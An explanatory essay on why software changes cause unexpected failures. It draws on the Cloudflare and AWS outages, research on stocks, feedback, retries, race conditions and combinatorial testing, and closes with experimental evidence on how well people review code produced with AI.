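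At 11:05 UTC, engineers began letting database users see descriptions of some underlying tables. The users could already reach the data in these tables indirectly, and making the permission explicit would allow finer control over access. The new descriptions were accurate, so the change worked as the engineers intended.

Another part of the system regularly queried the database for a list of the columns in one table. The query specified the table's name but not which database contained it. This had never mattered, because the results had included only one database. Now the results also included the underlying tables, so the same columns appeared more than once.

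The system used this list to build a file for Bot Management, a service that estimates whether each request to a website comes from a person or a program. Each row became a "feature", a trait that a machine-learning model uses to make the estimate. The file normally contained about 60 features, but the duplicates brought it to more than 200.

The software that handles traffic on Cloudflare's machines sets aside memory for these features in advance to save time. Its limit was 200 features, more than three times the number it needed. The software checked the number of features but had no code to handle the error when the check failed, so it crashed. Cloudflare's storage and login services depended on the same software and began to fail too, and many customers could not log in to their control panels.

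Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of its traffic software, and the effect on each customer depended partly on which version they were using. Those on the new version got error pages. The old version kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Customers on the old version who used the score to block bots would have turned away real people, while those who didn't use it noticed nothing.

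Engineers had trouble tracing these symptoms to their cause. The system built a new file every five minutes, and the file was bad only if the request reached a part of the database that already had the new permissions. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again, which made the engineers suspect an attack. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, also went down. The engineers also spent time on the storage service, whose errors were a consequence of the problem. They stopped the system from producing bad files at 14:24, nearly three hours after customers saw the first errors, and most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30.

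To prevent the outage, a reviewer of the permission change would have had to connect several facts: a request somewhere did not name its database, each row of the answer became a feature, and the traffic software accepted at most 200 features and would crash if given more. None of these facts is hard to understand, but as with "admin", it was hard to know that all of them were relevant to a change about something else.

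### Where modular design helps

The standard reply is that modular design should spare programmers from having to reason about these problems. Each module has a clear specification of what it does, and other modules depend only on that specification. Someone who changes a module then has to check only that it still meets its specification. Dijkstra's case for abstraction depends on the same idea.

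This reply is correct for a large class of changes. In the access program, "suspended", "hold" and "admin" affect access only through "locked". If a programmer rewrites the line about locks without changing its truth table, no row of the access table can change, so a reviewer doesn't need to check the access line. Jönsson and Lindvall describe slicing, a more general technique that divides a program into the code connected with a particular variable and the rest. Changes to the connected code that concern this variable are guaranteed not to affect the rest.

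The reply doesn't cover changes to the promise itself. "Admin" was a true-or-false value both before and after the change, so the other lines kept working without any error message. But its meaning had changed, and the line about locks relied on the old meaning. Programming languages in the Modula family make programmers state which names other parts of the program can see. According to Green and Blackwell, this reduces hidden dependencies but makes programs harder to modify. Such a declaration would show a reviewer that other modules may use "admin", but not that one of them uses it to let people past a legal hold.

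This problem would not have occurred if the line about locks had checked a separate condition, such as "exempt from holds", instead of "admin". But there was little reason to separate the two privileges when only administrators had either. Programmers can't name every possible distinction, and they often don't learn which ones they needed until a later change makes them matter.

Other parts may also rely on behaviour that nobody promised. Nothing in Cloudflare's account suggests that the database was guaranteed to list columns from only one place. The programmers who wrote the request assumed that it would, and for a long time it did. The connection also ran through a database, a file and a worldwide network, so analysing any one program's code would have missed most of it. Jönsson and Lindvall had warned that existing methods of impact analysis were poorly suited to systems whose parts are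 linked by shared data.

Putting features in separate modules doesn't necessarily make their interactions easier to find, either. Santos, at the Federal University of Bahia, compared Java programs that kept each feature's code in its own module with programs that marked optional code in place. People looking for bugs showed no significant difference in correctness, understanding or speed. The experiment may have missed a real difference, but its results don't support the idea that separation is enough.

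Modules can still limit the damage if they check the data they receive from one another. In the Fortran database that Letovsky and Soloway used, one routine limited the number of records to what the program had room for. Another checked the number again when it read the file, and if there were too many, it would print a message and return an error to the code that had called it. Letovsky and Soloway considered the second check redundant because the first ensured that the file could never be too large, but that is true only until somebody changes how the program creates the file. After the outage, Cloudflare decided to handle the configuration files its own systems produce as carefully as it handles files from users.

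## Feedback, delay and timing

A truth table gives one result for each combination of inputs, regardless of what happened earlier. This is enough for the access rule, but many programs retain information from earlier events, such as a queue of unanswered requests. Their behaviour depends on their history as well as their current inputs, so a reader can't find all the consequences of a change by examining one state at a time.

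Feedback and delay make the behaviour of interacting logic especially hard to follow. Feedback occurs when a result becomes one of its own causes, and a delay is the time between an action and its effect. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, compares hammering a nail with ordering dinner. A person can safely follow the rule "if the nail sticks out, hit it", because each blow takes effect at once. A hungry person who acted the same way in a restaurant would order another meal every time the waiter passed, until the first one arrived.

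### When is the store fullest?

People have trouble understanding how a quantity builds up, even without feedback or delay. Researchers call such a quantity a stock, and whatever adds to it or drains it a flow. In *Why don’t well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) gave 173 graduate students a graph of how many people entered and left a department store each minute for half an hour. Most of the students were at MIT, all had taken calculus, and 71% had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

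The store was fullest at minute 13, where the two lines crossed, because more people entered than left before then and more left than entered afterward.

| Question | Correct minute | Students who got it right |
|---|---|---|
| When did the most people enter? | 4 | 96% |
| When did the most people leave? | 21 | 95% |
| When were the most people in the store? | 13 | 44% |
| When were the fewest people in the store? | 30 | 31% |

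The students could clearly read the graph. On the third question, 29% of them made the most common mistake, which was to choose minute 8, when arrivals exceeded departures by the most. But the store kept filling for another five minutes.

The problem involves only one stock and two flows, which is within the limit on how many variables people can relate at once. Cronin and colleagues also tested other explanations. Students did no better on the questions about the stock when the graph covered 12 minutes instead of 30, or when they got the numbers in a table. A story about a bathtub or two cars made no significant difference either, although those groups had fewer than 20 people each. In another experiment, 37 students had to calculate how many people would be in a store that started empty after each of five minutes, if ten people entered and five left every minute. Almost half got this wrong,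 mostly by answering 5 every time instead of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25.

In the last experiment, 282 students drew their own graphs of the number of people in the store. Of the 46% who drew it incorrectly, 71% gave it the same shape as the inflow or the net flow. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, the assumption that a stock rises and falls with the flow into it.

A queue of requests is also a stock. Suppose that a server can answer 100 requests per second and gets a short burst of traffic:

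| Second | Requests arriving | Requests answered | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 2 | 130 | 100 | 30 |
| 3 | 150 | 100 | 80 |
| 4 | 120 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 90 | 100 | 90 |

Traffic peaks in second 3, but the queue peaks later. By second 6 traffic is back to its starting level, and 90 requests are still waiting. If nothing else changes, the server needs nine more seconds to clear them. An engineer who expected the queue to follow the traffic would think the trouble was over at second 6.

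### The beer game

Sterman studied feedback and delay with a board game about supplying beer. Four players act as a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill the orders they receive and place their own with the next player up the chain, and the beer takes several weeks to arrive. A case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and a case that a player owes but can't deliver costs a dollar. Customers buy four cases a week at first and eight from week 5 on. Only the retailer sees the customers' orders, and the players may not discuss what they are doing.

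Sterman analysed eleven games with 44 players, including students and senior executives. Retailers' orders peaked around week 16, and factories' orders peaked around week 20 at an average of 32 cases, four times what customers were buying. Players ran out of beer and fell behind on their orders, then ended up with far too much stock. On average, a team's costs were ten times those of a simple ordering rule that used the same limited information.

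He found that a formula described most players' orders well:

`order = expected demand + a × (target − stock − b × beer on order)`

Here a is the fraction of a shortfall that the player tries to make up each week, and b is the fraction of the beer already on order that the player takes into account. In simulations the best value for both was 1. The players' average for b was only 0.34, so they largely forgot about beer that was on its way. One factory manager, with a at 0.65 and b at 0, ordered about two-thirds of the missing beer three weeks in a row before any of it arrived. The manager's orders reached 50 cases a week, and the stock later reached 69 cases.

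Sterman had records of 48 games but discarded most of them because of bookkeeping errors. Discarding them slightly favoured players who understood the game, so it probably didn't exaggerate the problem. The players lacked information about one another, but the orders they neglected were their own, which they had written down. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, found that the swings persist even when everyone knows the distribution of customer demand.

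After the game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what customers had ordered. Most drew demand rising steeply and then collapsing, and blamed the customers for their losses. Some didn't believe him when he showed them the real orders. Cloudflare's engineers made a similar mistake by suspecting an attack when their network kept failing and recovering.

### Running a simulated town

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner gave people much larger systems to manage, including a developing country called Tamaland and a small town called Lohhausen. *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität* (Dörner, 1983) describes how participants ran Lohhausen for 120 simulated months. They learned, for example, that many young people were out of work, that the swimming pool needed new tiles and that transport links were poor. They could ask questions and make any decision, and a computer calculated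 the effects.

The least successful players took up whichever problem was most conspicuous and dropped it as soon as another stood out more. Successful players kept to their priorities for longer and backed up each main decision with several supporting ones. Dörner reports that neither intelligence nor a scientific education explained the difference.

The evidence from these towns is weaker than that from the beer game. Scattered Thoughts' *notes on the logic of failure* (2016), a critical summary of Dörner's later book, points out that it is unclear how the simulations determined the result of each action, so the experimenters strongly influenced which behaviour succeeded. It suggests treating the studies as exploratory. In his lecture, Dörner also compared only the best players with the worst, which makes the differences look larger than they would across the whole group.

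### How three attempts become 27 calls

Software has feedback loops too, and programmers often create them with precautions that are sensible on their own. Networks sometimes lose messages, so a program that gets no answer usually tries again.

Suppose that a shop's website asks an orders service for a customer's history. The orders service asks an accounts service, which asks a database. Each of these three layers makes up to three attempts before it reports failure to the layer above. If the database stops answering:

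- The accounts service calls the database three times and gives up.
- The orders service sees this as one failed attempt and makes two more, so the database gets nine calls.
- The website sees all of that as one failed attempt and makes two more, so the database gets 27 calls.

If each of n layers tries a failing database call three times, one customer click can produce 3^n calls, which is 27 for three layers and 81 for four. A programmer who reads the code for any one layer sees only "try three times", and when the database is working, each click produces a single call. Letting only one layer retry would limit the number to three.

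### Failures that outlast their cause

These retries can keep a system down after the original fault has gone. Suppose the shop gets 500 requests per second and its database can handle 1,000 calls per second. The accounts service waits one second for each answer before retrying, and the other layers wait long enough for it to finish. Then the database freezes for ten seconds.

In the first second, 500 calls join the queue. In the next second 1,000 join, because the accounts service retries the earlier requests while sending new ones, and in the third 1,500 join. After ten seconds the queue contains 27,500 calls. The database now resumes work at full speed, but it would need more than 27 seconds to clear the queue even if no more calls came. By the time it answers a call, the accounts service has timed out and sent another, so the answer is never used.

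Every request now fails and makes all 27 of its calls, so the load climbs towards 500 × 27, or 13,500 calls per second. The queue can't shrink because calls join it much faster than they leave. The shop is now kept down by the same 500 requests per second that it handled well before the freeze. To let the queue drain, engineers would have to cut traffic to below 37 requests per second (1,000 ÷ 27), temporarily turning away more than nine in ten customers.

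Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named this pattern in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*. They call a system *stable* if its load is low enough for it to recover from a temporary overload by itself. A system is *vulnerable* if it can handle its normal load but a temporary overload could cause a failure that then sustains itself. The shop is stable below 37 requests per second and vulnerable at 500.

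Companies run vulnerable systems on purpose because it is cheaper. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson et al., 2022) gives the example of a database that can handle 300 requests per second. If a cache (a store of recent answers) handles 90% of requests, the company can serve 3,000 per second. But if the cache fails at that load, all 3,000 requests per second go to the database, which is ten times what it can handle.

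Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of them. The failures most often lasted 4 to 10 hours, and one lasted over three days. At least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in the previous decade were metastable failures. The researchers relied on their own judgement where reports were vague, and companies don't publish reports on most small failures, so these figures don't measure how common metastable failures are overall.

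The engineer Marc Brooker welcomed the work of Bronson and colleagues but thought they overstated its novelty. He noted that people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew such problems well (Brooker, 2021).

### Race conditions

Timing can also change a result when nothing builds up. Suppose the document system from earlier sections lets users delete any document that isn't under a legal hold. To delete a document, the program checks that the document has no hold (D1) and then removes it (D2). To place a hold, another part of the program checks that the document exists (H1) and then records the hold (H2). Each process stops if its check fails.

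Each process is correct by itself. If a user and a lawyer act on the same document at the same moment, the four steps can happen in six different orders:

| Order of steps | What happens |
|---|---|
| D1, D2, H1, H2 | The document is gone, and the lawyer learns this |
| H1, H2, D1, D2 | The hold is in place, and the user can't delete the document |
| D1, H1, D2, H2 | **The system records a hold on a deleted document** |
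| D1, H1, H2, D2 | **The user deletes a document under a hold** |
| H1, D1, D2, H2 | **The system records a hold on a deleted document** |
| H1, D1, H2, D2 | **The user deletes a document under a hold** |

This is a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which process reaches a step first. In the four bad orders, both checks are correct when made, but one is no longer true by the time the program acts on it. A programmer can prevent this by combining each check and the action after it into a single step that nothing can interrupt, so that only the two good orders remain.

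Two processes with three steps each can interleave in 20 orders, which is the number of ways to choose the three of six positions that go to the first process. With ten steps each, there are 184,756 orders. A reader doesn't have to consider every order if only a few steps affect one another, but does have to know which steps those are.

The orders are also not equally likely. If D1 and D2 are a thousandth of a second apart, a tester could delete documents all day without a lawyer's hold ever falling between the two steps. The fault becomes more likely when something slows the program down.

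### The AWS outage of 20 October 2025

*Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how a delay of this kind set off a major outage at AWS, which rents out computing services to other companies. The outage began in data centres in Virginia at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October.

DynamoDB is a database service on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's system for turning names into numerical addresses. One AWS program, the Planner, regularly produces new plans for which addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect independently, so that the work can continue if one copy fails. Two of them collided:

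1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use. It was, and the Enactor began updating a list of addresses, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans. A second Enactor took one of these and quickly applied it to the whole list.
3. The second Enactor then started its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
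4. At the same time, the slow Enactor got to DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check was long out of date, but it made that check only once, at the start.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and every address for the service disappeared with it.

The deletion also left the records in a state that prevented every Enactor from applying later plans, so engineers had to repair the records by hand. Each rule makes sense on its own. Three Enactors are safer than one, an Enactor should check that its plan is new, and something has to delete old plans. As with the legal hold, the trouble came from a program relying on the result of an earlier check when that result was no longer true.

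Engineers identified the problem with the address records within 50 minutes and had restored them by 2:25 am. By then, many of the leases that AWS uses to keep track of its physical servers had expired. Leases are temporary records that a management program has to renew every few minutes, which it could not do without DynamoDB. When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to renew so many leases that the attempts timed out, and each failure added more work to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It fits the description of a metastable failure, since the backlog was sustaining itself after the original fault had gone.

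AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. After trying several other measures, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 am and restarted some of the machines, which emptied their queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 am, but further backlogs disrupted other services until 2:20 pm. The outage lasted more than fourteen hours, although the address records were wrong for less than three of them. It also affected services outside AWS, including the messaging app Signal, according to Heise's *AWS Outage* (2025).

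### Do logs, graphs and practice help?

Engineers have logs, graphs and years of practice, and the graphs give them one clear advantage over people in a laboratory. Cronin and colleagues showed students only the flows, whereas an engineer can usually plot the length of a queue directly instead of inferring it. But this helps only with what has already happened. An engineer can't yet plot what a new retry rule will do during a future overload.

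The evidence on whether practice helps is mixed. In one of the stock-and-flow experiments, Cronin and colleagues told 32 students which of their answers were wrong and let them try again for up to an hour. The share who had correctly identified when the store was fullest rose from 16% on the first attempt to 81% by the sixth, and the rest never did. Feedback evidently helped, though some students may have found the right minute by elimination, and engineers rarely get that many attempts at the same outage in so short a time.

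Training in the right concepts may not be enough, either. The blog Isegoria quotes a passage from Dörner's book about an experiment on such training. Dörner taught one group about feedback and critical variables, and another a formal method for making decisions. Both groups said the training had been moderately helpful, but they performed no better than a control group. Dörner concluded that they had learned to talk about complex systems without learning to manage them.

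None of these participants was running a system they had worked on for years. For working engineers, the evidence comes mainly from outages. Bronson and colleagues observe that metastable failures are much easier to explain in hindsight than to predict, and Huang and colleagues warn that engineers who change code or settings without understanding such a failure can make it worse. At AWS, engineers found the faulty records quickly but took about three hours to get the leases back. These cases are a biased sample, because nobody writes an incident report about an overload an engineer foresaw and prevented.

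Engineers can also use models to predict behavior they can't work out by intuition. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines mathematical models of queues with simulations and test versions of a service. It uses a simple but realistic example to show how an engineer can predict the conditions under which a service becomes vulnerable with these tools. The engineer still has to know about the retries, queues and time limits to include them in the model.

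## How many conditions must coincide for software to fail

Researchers have examined hundreds of ordinary software failures and found that most required one or two conditions to hold at once. The outages at Cloudflare and AWS each required several, but such famous cases may not be typical.

### Counting conditions in failure reports

*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) counts the conditions needed to trigger a failure. If a microwave oven's controller fails when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes, whatever the other settings, the count is two. A presentation published by NASA (2012) describes another two-condition failure, which occurred when an altitude adjustment was at 0 metres and a flow rate was below 2.2 litres per minute.

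Kuhn and his colleagues analysed 329 error reports from a large system that NASA was building to manage scientific data. They compared the results with earlier studies of medical devices, the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server. Kuhn works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which later added two more sets of data. The table, from NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (2010), shows the share of failures that needed no more than a given number of conditions:

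| Conditions | Medical devices | Browser | Server | NASA system | Network security | Aircraft collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% | 17% | not reported |
| 2 or fewer | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% | 62% | 53% |
| 3 or fewer | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 87% | 74% |
| 4 or fewer | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% | 89% |
| 5 or fewer | 100% | 99% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
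| 6 or fewer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Researchers planted the faults in the collision-avoidance software. The failures in the other five columns occurred naturally, and 87% to 99% of them needed no more than three conditions. NIST also looked at 3,045 security flaws that let an attacker make a service unavailable, and 93% needed only one condition. A tutorial from SBA Research (2019) adds several newer data sets, including failures of the MySQL database and the NeoKylin operating system, and still reports no failure that needed more than six conditions.

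A single condition can cause a very serious failure. As Kuhn and colleagues point out, the Ariane 5 rocket was lost because its horizontal velocity was higher than its predecessor's, which was enough to make a numerical conversion fail. On the USS Yorktown, a zero in one database field led to a division by zero, which crashed the local network and disabled the ship.

A failure of this kind usually happens when all of its conditions hold, so the rule for it joins them with AND. Even a failure with five conditions may be easy to understand once someone has written them down.

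### Why the numbers are low

One possible explanation is that most decisions in a program are simple. NIST counted the variables in 7,685 if-statements and loops from aircraft software. About 74% had one variable and 98% had no more than three, although one had 19.

Most of the failures needed more conditions than a typical if-statement contains. This makes sense because a program may reach a faulty line only after passing several if-statements. A single variable can also stand for several conditions, as "locked" does in the access line, which contains only three variables.

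NIST also suggests that testing and use remove the simplest faults first, leaving faults that need more conditions to cause a failure. The data only partly support this. Failures of the NASA system, which was still in development, had about the same distribution as the if-statements, and the network security products, which were already in use, had far fewer failures that needed only one condition. But the medical devices were also in use, and two-thirds of their failures needed only one.

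### Threads and events

Timing bugs follow a similar pattern, with the thread as the unit. A thread is a part of a program that can run at the same time as other parts. *Learning from Mistakes* (Lu, Park and colleagues, 2008) studied 105 timing bugs in MySQL, Apache, Mozilla and OpenOffice. A busy server can have hundreds or thousands of threads, but 101 of the 105 bugs involved no more than two.

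The researchers also counted how many memory accesses (steps in which a thread reads or changes stored data, or takes or releases a lock) had to happen in a particular order to guarantee the bug:

| Accesses that must happen in a certain order | Bugs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 25 |
| 3 | 53 |
| 4 | 12 |
| More than 4 | 8 |

In one MySQL bug, a thread checked that a value existed and then used it, but another thread could delete the value in between. The race between a deletion and a legal hold has the same form. Heavy traffic makes such bugs more frequent, mostly because it gives two threads more chances to run in the wrong order.

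These bugs are probably easier to explain than most. Users tend not to report faults they can't reproduce, and Lu and colleagues chose from reports that already described the cause clearly. Even so, many of the programmers' first fixes were wrong.

*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 severe failures in five systems that store or process data across many machines. It counted the events, such as starting a service or writing a file, needed to reproduce each failure. One event was enough for 23% of the failures, 50% needed two, and 17% needed three. Of the 198 failures, 98% could occur with only three machines.

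For example, one failure in a distributed file system required three events. A user uploaded a block of data and then added to it, and a second machine started up. The system should then have copied the block to the second machine. But its list of blocks to copy still had the version number from before the addition, so the first machine did not send the block. The data remained on one machine and could have been lost if that machine broke down.

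Uploading, adding and starting a machine are all routine, and developers had tested each of them heavily. The failure required all three in a particular order. Order also mattered in 88% of the failures with more than one event. Some events also had to meet specific requirements, such as writing to a particular block. A combination of only a few events can therefore still be hard to find.

Of the 198 failures, 48 affected all or most users. In 92% of these 48, the software detected a non-fatal error but handled it badly, much as Cloudflare's software detected too many features and crashed. Yuan and colleagues judged that simple tests of the error-handling code would have exposed the fault in 58% of the 48.

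### Finding the right few

Three conditions are no more than people could relate at once in the 2005 bar-graph experiment, so people should be able to understand most of these failures. The difficulty is often finding the few conditions that matter.

A program with 100 on-off conditions has 4,950 pairs of conditions. Each pair has four possible settings (both on, both off, only the first on, or only the second on), which makes 19,800 settings in all. The 161,700 triples have eight settings each, or 1,293,600 in all. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each setting would need 55 hours for the pairs and about 3,600 hours for the triples.

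Real programs can be much larger. *Variability Bugs in Highly Configurable Systems* (2018) describes a collection of 98 bugs, from Linux and three other systems, that appear only with certain features on or off. The versions of Linux in the collection have between 3,463 and 5,504 options, according to *Feature-Interaction Aware Configuration Prioritization for Configurable Code* (2019). Even 3,463 options form about six million pairs. Yet 41 of the 98 bugs needed only one feature and the other 57 needed two to five, according to *A Variability Fault Localization Approach for Software Product Lines* (2021). Many of them appeared when a feature was off, so a tester who only switched features on would have missed them.

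### Covering arrays

Testers can deal with this problem without knowing which conditions matter, because one test covers many combinations. A test that gives a value to each of 100 conditions includes one setting of each of the 4,950 pairs. Ten carefully chosen tests are enough to include all 19,800 possible settings of those pairs.

A covering array is a set of tests that includes every combination of settings for any t conditions. For three switches and t = 2, four tests are enough. One has all the switches off, and each of the others has a different pair of switches on. For any two switches, all four combinations of on and off appear in the set.

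The method also works for choices with more than two options. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, give an example with three operating systems, three browsers, two kinds of network and two databases. These have 34 valid combinations, but nine tests cover every valid pair of options. They also compared 295,624 sets of tests on open-source programs and found that the share of value combinations a set covered was a valid predictor of how well it detected faults.

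According to NIST, the number of tests in a covering array grows in proportion to

`v^t × log n`

for n conditions with v possible values each. Adding conditions therefore costs little. For ten on-off conditions, 13 tests cover every triple. For 34 conditions, 33 tests are enough, whereas the full truth table has about 17 billion rows. Raising t is more expensive, since each step multiplies the number of tests by roughly v.

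### Testing the access rule

The access rule had six conditions after a programmer changed "admin" to include support staff, which accidentally let them open documents under a legal hold. These six tests cover all the pairs:

| Test | owner | shared | suspended | hold | administrator | support | access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | false | false | false | false | false | no |
| 2 | true | true | true | false | true | false | no |
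| 3 | true | true | false | true | true | false | **yes** |
| 4 | true | false | true | true | false | true | no |
| 5 | false | true | true | true | false | true | no |
| 6 | false | false | false | false | true | true | no |

The program gives these answers both before and after the change, so the tests do not expose the fault. Test 4 comes close to exposing it. A support worker tries to open her own document, which is under a hold, but her account is suspended, so the program would refuse her anyway.

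The fault needs five conditions to coincide: a hold, no suspension, support status, no administrator status, and either ownership or sharing. A set of tests is sure to include this combination only if it covers every setting of five conditions:

| What the tests cover | Fewest tests | Sure to expose the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Every setting of two conditions | 6 | no |
| Every setting of three conditions | 12 | no |
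| Every setting of four conditions | 21 | no |
| Every setting of five conditions | 32 | **yes** |
| The full truth table | 64 | **yes** |

One way to get the 32 tests is to take every row with an even number of true conditions. Once any five conditions have values, only one value of the sixth makes the count even, so each setting of those five appears exactly once.

The fault shows up in three of the 64 rows. Six random tests, with repeats allowed, would therefore expose it about 25% of the time (1 − (61/64)^6), and 32 would expose it about 78% of the time. Because faults with five conditions are so rare in the records, a team that relied on the failure studies might well test only pairs or triples and could easily miss this one.

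### Are the recorded failures too simple?

Failure records include only the failures that somebody noticed and diagnosed, and these may need fewer conditions than the rest. A fault that requires particular values of two on-off conditions appears in a quarter of all combinations, while a fault that requires six appears in one in 64. *Detecting Performance-Relevant Changes in Configurable Software Systems* (2025) describes an experiment with ten independent options, where a slowdown that needs all ten appears in one of 1,024 configurations, so users could run such a program for years without encountering it.

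The records are also incomplete. Only 109 of 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices had enough information for researchers to count the conditions. Other errors may instead make failures look more complex. Some Mozilla and Apache reports left it unclear whether a condition was necessary, so some of the highest counts may be too high, according to Kuhn and colleagues.

This problem doesn't affect the planted faults in the collision-avoidance software, because the researchers knew about them in advance. These faults needed more conditions than most natural failures did, as we would expect if the records miss complex faults. But the difference could also reflect which faults the researchers chose to plant.

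*Test them all, is it worth it?* (Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues, 2017) provides better evidence because it covers every configuration of a real program. JHipster generates web applications from a list of options, such as which database to use. The researchers spent eight person-months preparing the tests, then ran all 26,256 configurations on 80 machines over four nights. Of these configurations, 35.7% failed, and six faults explained 99.1% of the failures. Five of these faults needed two options to coincide, and the other needed four.

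JHipster's developers had been testing 12 configurations they considered representative, and these revealed none of the six faults. Random sets of 12 revealed 2.7 of the six on average. The developers ran the same 12 tests after every change and had probably already fixed anything those tests could reveal, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that they chose badly.

| Tests | Faults found by a covering array | Average found by random tests |
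|---|---|---|
| 8 (every single option) | 2 of 6 | 2.2 |
| 41 (every pair) | 5 of 6 | 4.5 |
| 126 (every triple) | 6 of 6 | 5.3 |

The array covering all triples of settings found the four-option fault partly by luck, because such an array also includes many combinations of four settings. Random tests did nearly as well as the arrays because each of these faults affected many configurations. Covering arrays have a larger advantage when the bad combination is rare and involves few enough options that the array is certain to include it.

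The JHipster results make it less likely that the low numbers are due only to incomplete records. But they come from one program, and the researchers looked for applications that failed to compile or build. An application that builds and runs but gives the wrong people access would have passed.

### What the tests leave out

A covering array includes only the conditions that somebody listed. *Who is in Charge here?* (2025) examined 705 configuration settings and found that only 34% affected a program's behaviour independently. The rest interacted with constants or variables in the code, and a tester working from a list of settings might not know about those constants and variables.

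Testers also have to choose which values to try when a condition depends on a number. Cloudflare's software failed with more than 200 features, so tests with 60 and 150 features would both have passed. Kuhn and colleagues recommend dividing numbers into ranges within which the program should behave the same way, but someone has to know where the ranges begin and end. They also warn that the method may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on the order of events. This is a serious limitation for systems like those that Yuan and colleagues studied.

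Even a complete set of tests exposes a fault only if somebody knows what the program should do in each test, which NIST calls the most glaring problem. The fault is obvious when a JHipster application fails to build, but when the access program wrongly opens a held document for a support worker, it displays the document normally, with no error message. A tester who copied the expected answers from the changed program would see all 64 tests pass despite the fault.

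## Reviewing code written by AI

The person who reviews a change bears much of the responsibility for knowing what the program should do. The change is now often the work of a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code over many steps with little human input.

Suppose a manager asks a coding agent to let support staff see the dashboard. The agent edits the line that sets "admin", and the dashboard appears. The reviewer gets the same one-line diff as when a colleague made this change, with the same effect on documents under a legal hold. The logic is no harder to follow, but the reviewer is worse off in several ways.

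A colleague who typed the line had to decide where to make the change and might remember wondering what else used "admin", but the manager who asked the agent for a dashboard has no such memory. Confused programmers also often write awkward code, which prompts a reviewer to slow down, whereas an agent's code can have tidy names and a neat layout even when its logic is wrong. *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that novices can mistake plausible AI output for correct output. Reviewers also have far more code to read, and a long run of good results gives them less reason to read it closely.

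Experiments have measured the first of these disadvantages fairly directly. The evidence on the others is thinner.

### Looking for faults in familiar and unfamiliar code

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) compares how well people find faults in code they wrote themselves, code they produced with an AI chat, and code they had never seen. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers, all with at least basic knowledge of Java.

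Each of the three tasks needed only one method, a named piece of code that does a single job. One method removed the line break at the end of a text, another turned percentages into grades, and the third calculated invoices. Each participant wrote one method unaided, produced one with the chat, and only read the description of the third. The researchers didn't mention that a test of understanding would follow, so nobody had a reason to study the code unusually closely.

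The finished methods had to pass the researchers' tests. An experimenter then added mutations, which are small, deliberate faults used to check whether a reader or a test finds them. A mutation might replace a plus with a minus, reverse a condition, or increase a number by one. The experimenter added four to each method the participant had produced and five to the unseen one. Participants could see the task description and an example, but could not run the code or look anything up.

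| Code | Mutations found | Average time spent looking | Estimated time per mutation | Markings that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 32.5 s | 2.4% |
| Produced with the AI chat | 80% | 2 min 33 s | 41.6 s | 3.4% |
| Unseen | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 87.2 s | 12.7% |

The estimated times allow for differences between people and tasks, and all the differences between them are statistically significant.

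Participants took an average of 14 and a half minutes to produce a method with the chat and almost 25 minutes without it. With the chat, they spent 30 seconds longer looking for mutations but missed more of them, an average of 0.8 per method instead of 0.46. Whether the time saved is worth the extra missed faults depends on what the code does and who else checks it.

Participants who wrote their own code had an advantage partly because they remembered it. Participants said they had found 59% of the mutations in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the code from the chat. This result is harder to apply to real reviews because participants had seen a correct version before the experimenter changed it. An AI's mistakes are usually there from the start, so the reviewer has no correct version to remember. The chat users' lead over people reading unseen code might therefore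 be smaller in practice.

People who had written the code also had an advantage besides remembering the correct version. Five participants said they knew where to look for mutations because of the mistakes they had made while programming. A person who receives finished code lacks this experience.

The experiment used small tasks and a small open-weight AI model, Qwen3-32B, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. When the researchers gave the model only the description of the grades task, its first attempt failed in all ten trials. Participants therefore had to correct its work, and probably learned something about the code by doing so. Oertel and colleagues point out that a stronger model could leave people knowing less, because they would step in less often, or knowing more, because its code would be closer to what they expected.

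Someone reviewing an agent's work is often closest to the "unseen" case. The chat users wrote prompts, put the code into the program themselves and dealt with errors. A person who gives an agent a task and later receives a finished diff has done little of this. Like the participants with unseen code, they know what the code is for but not how it came to be that way. A reviewer at work has some advantages over those participants, such as being able to run the program and perhaps knowing the surrounding code.

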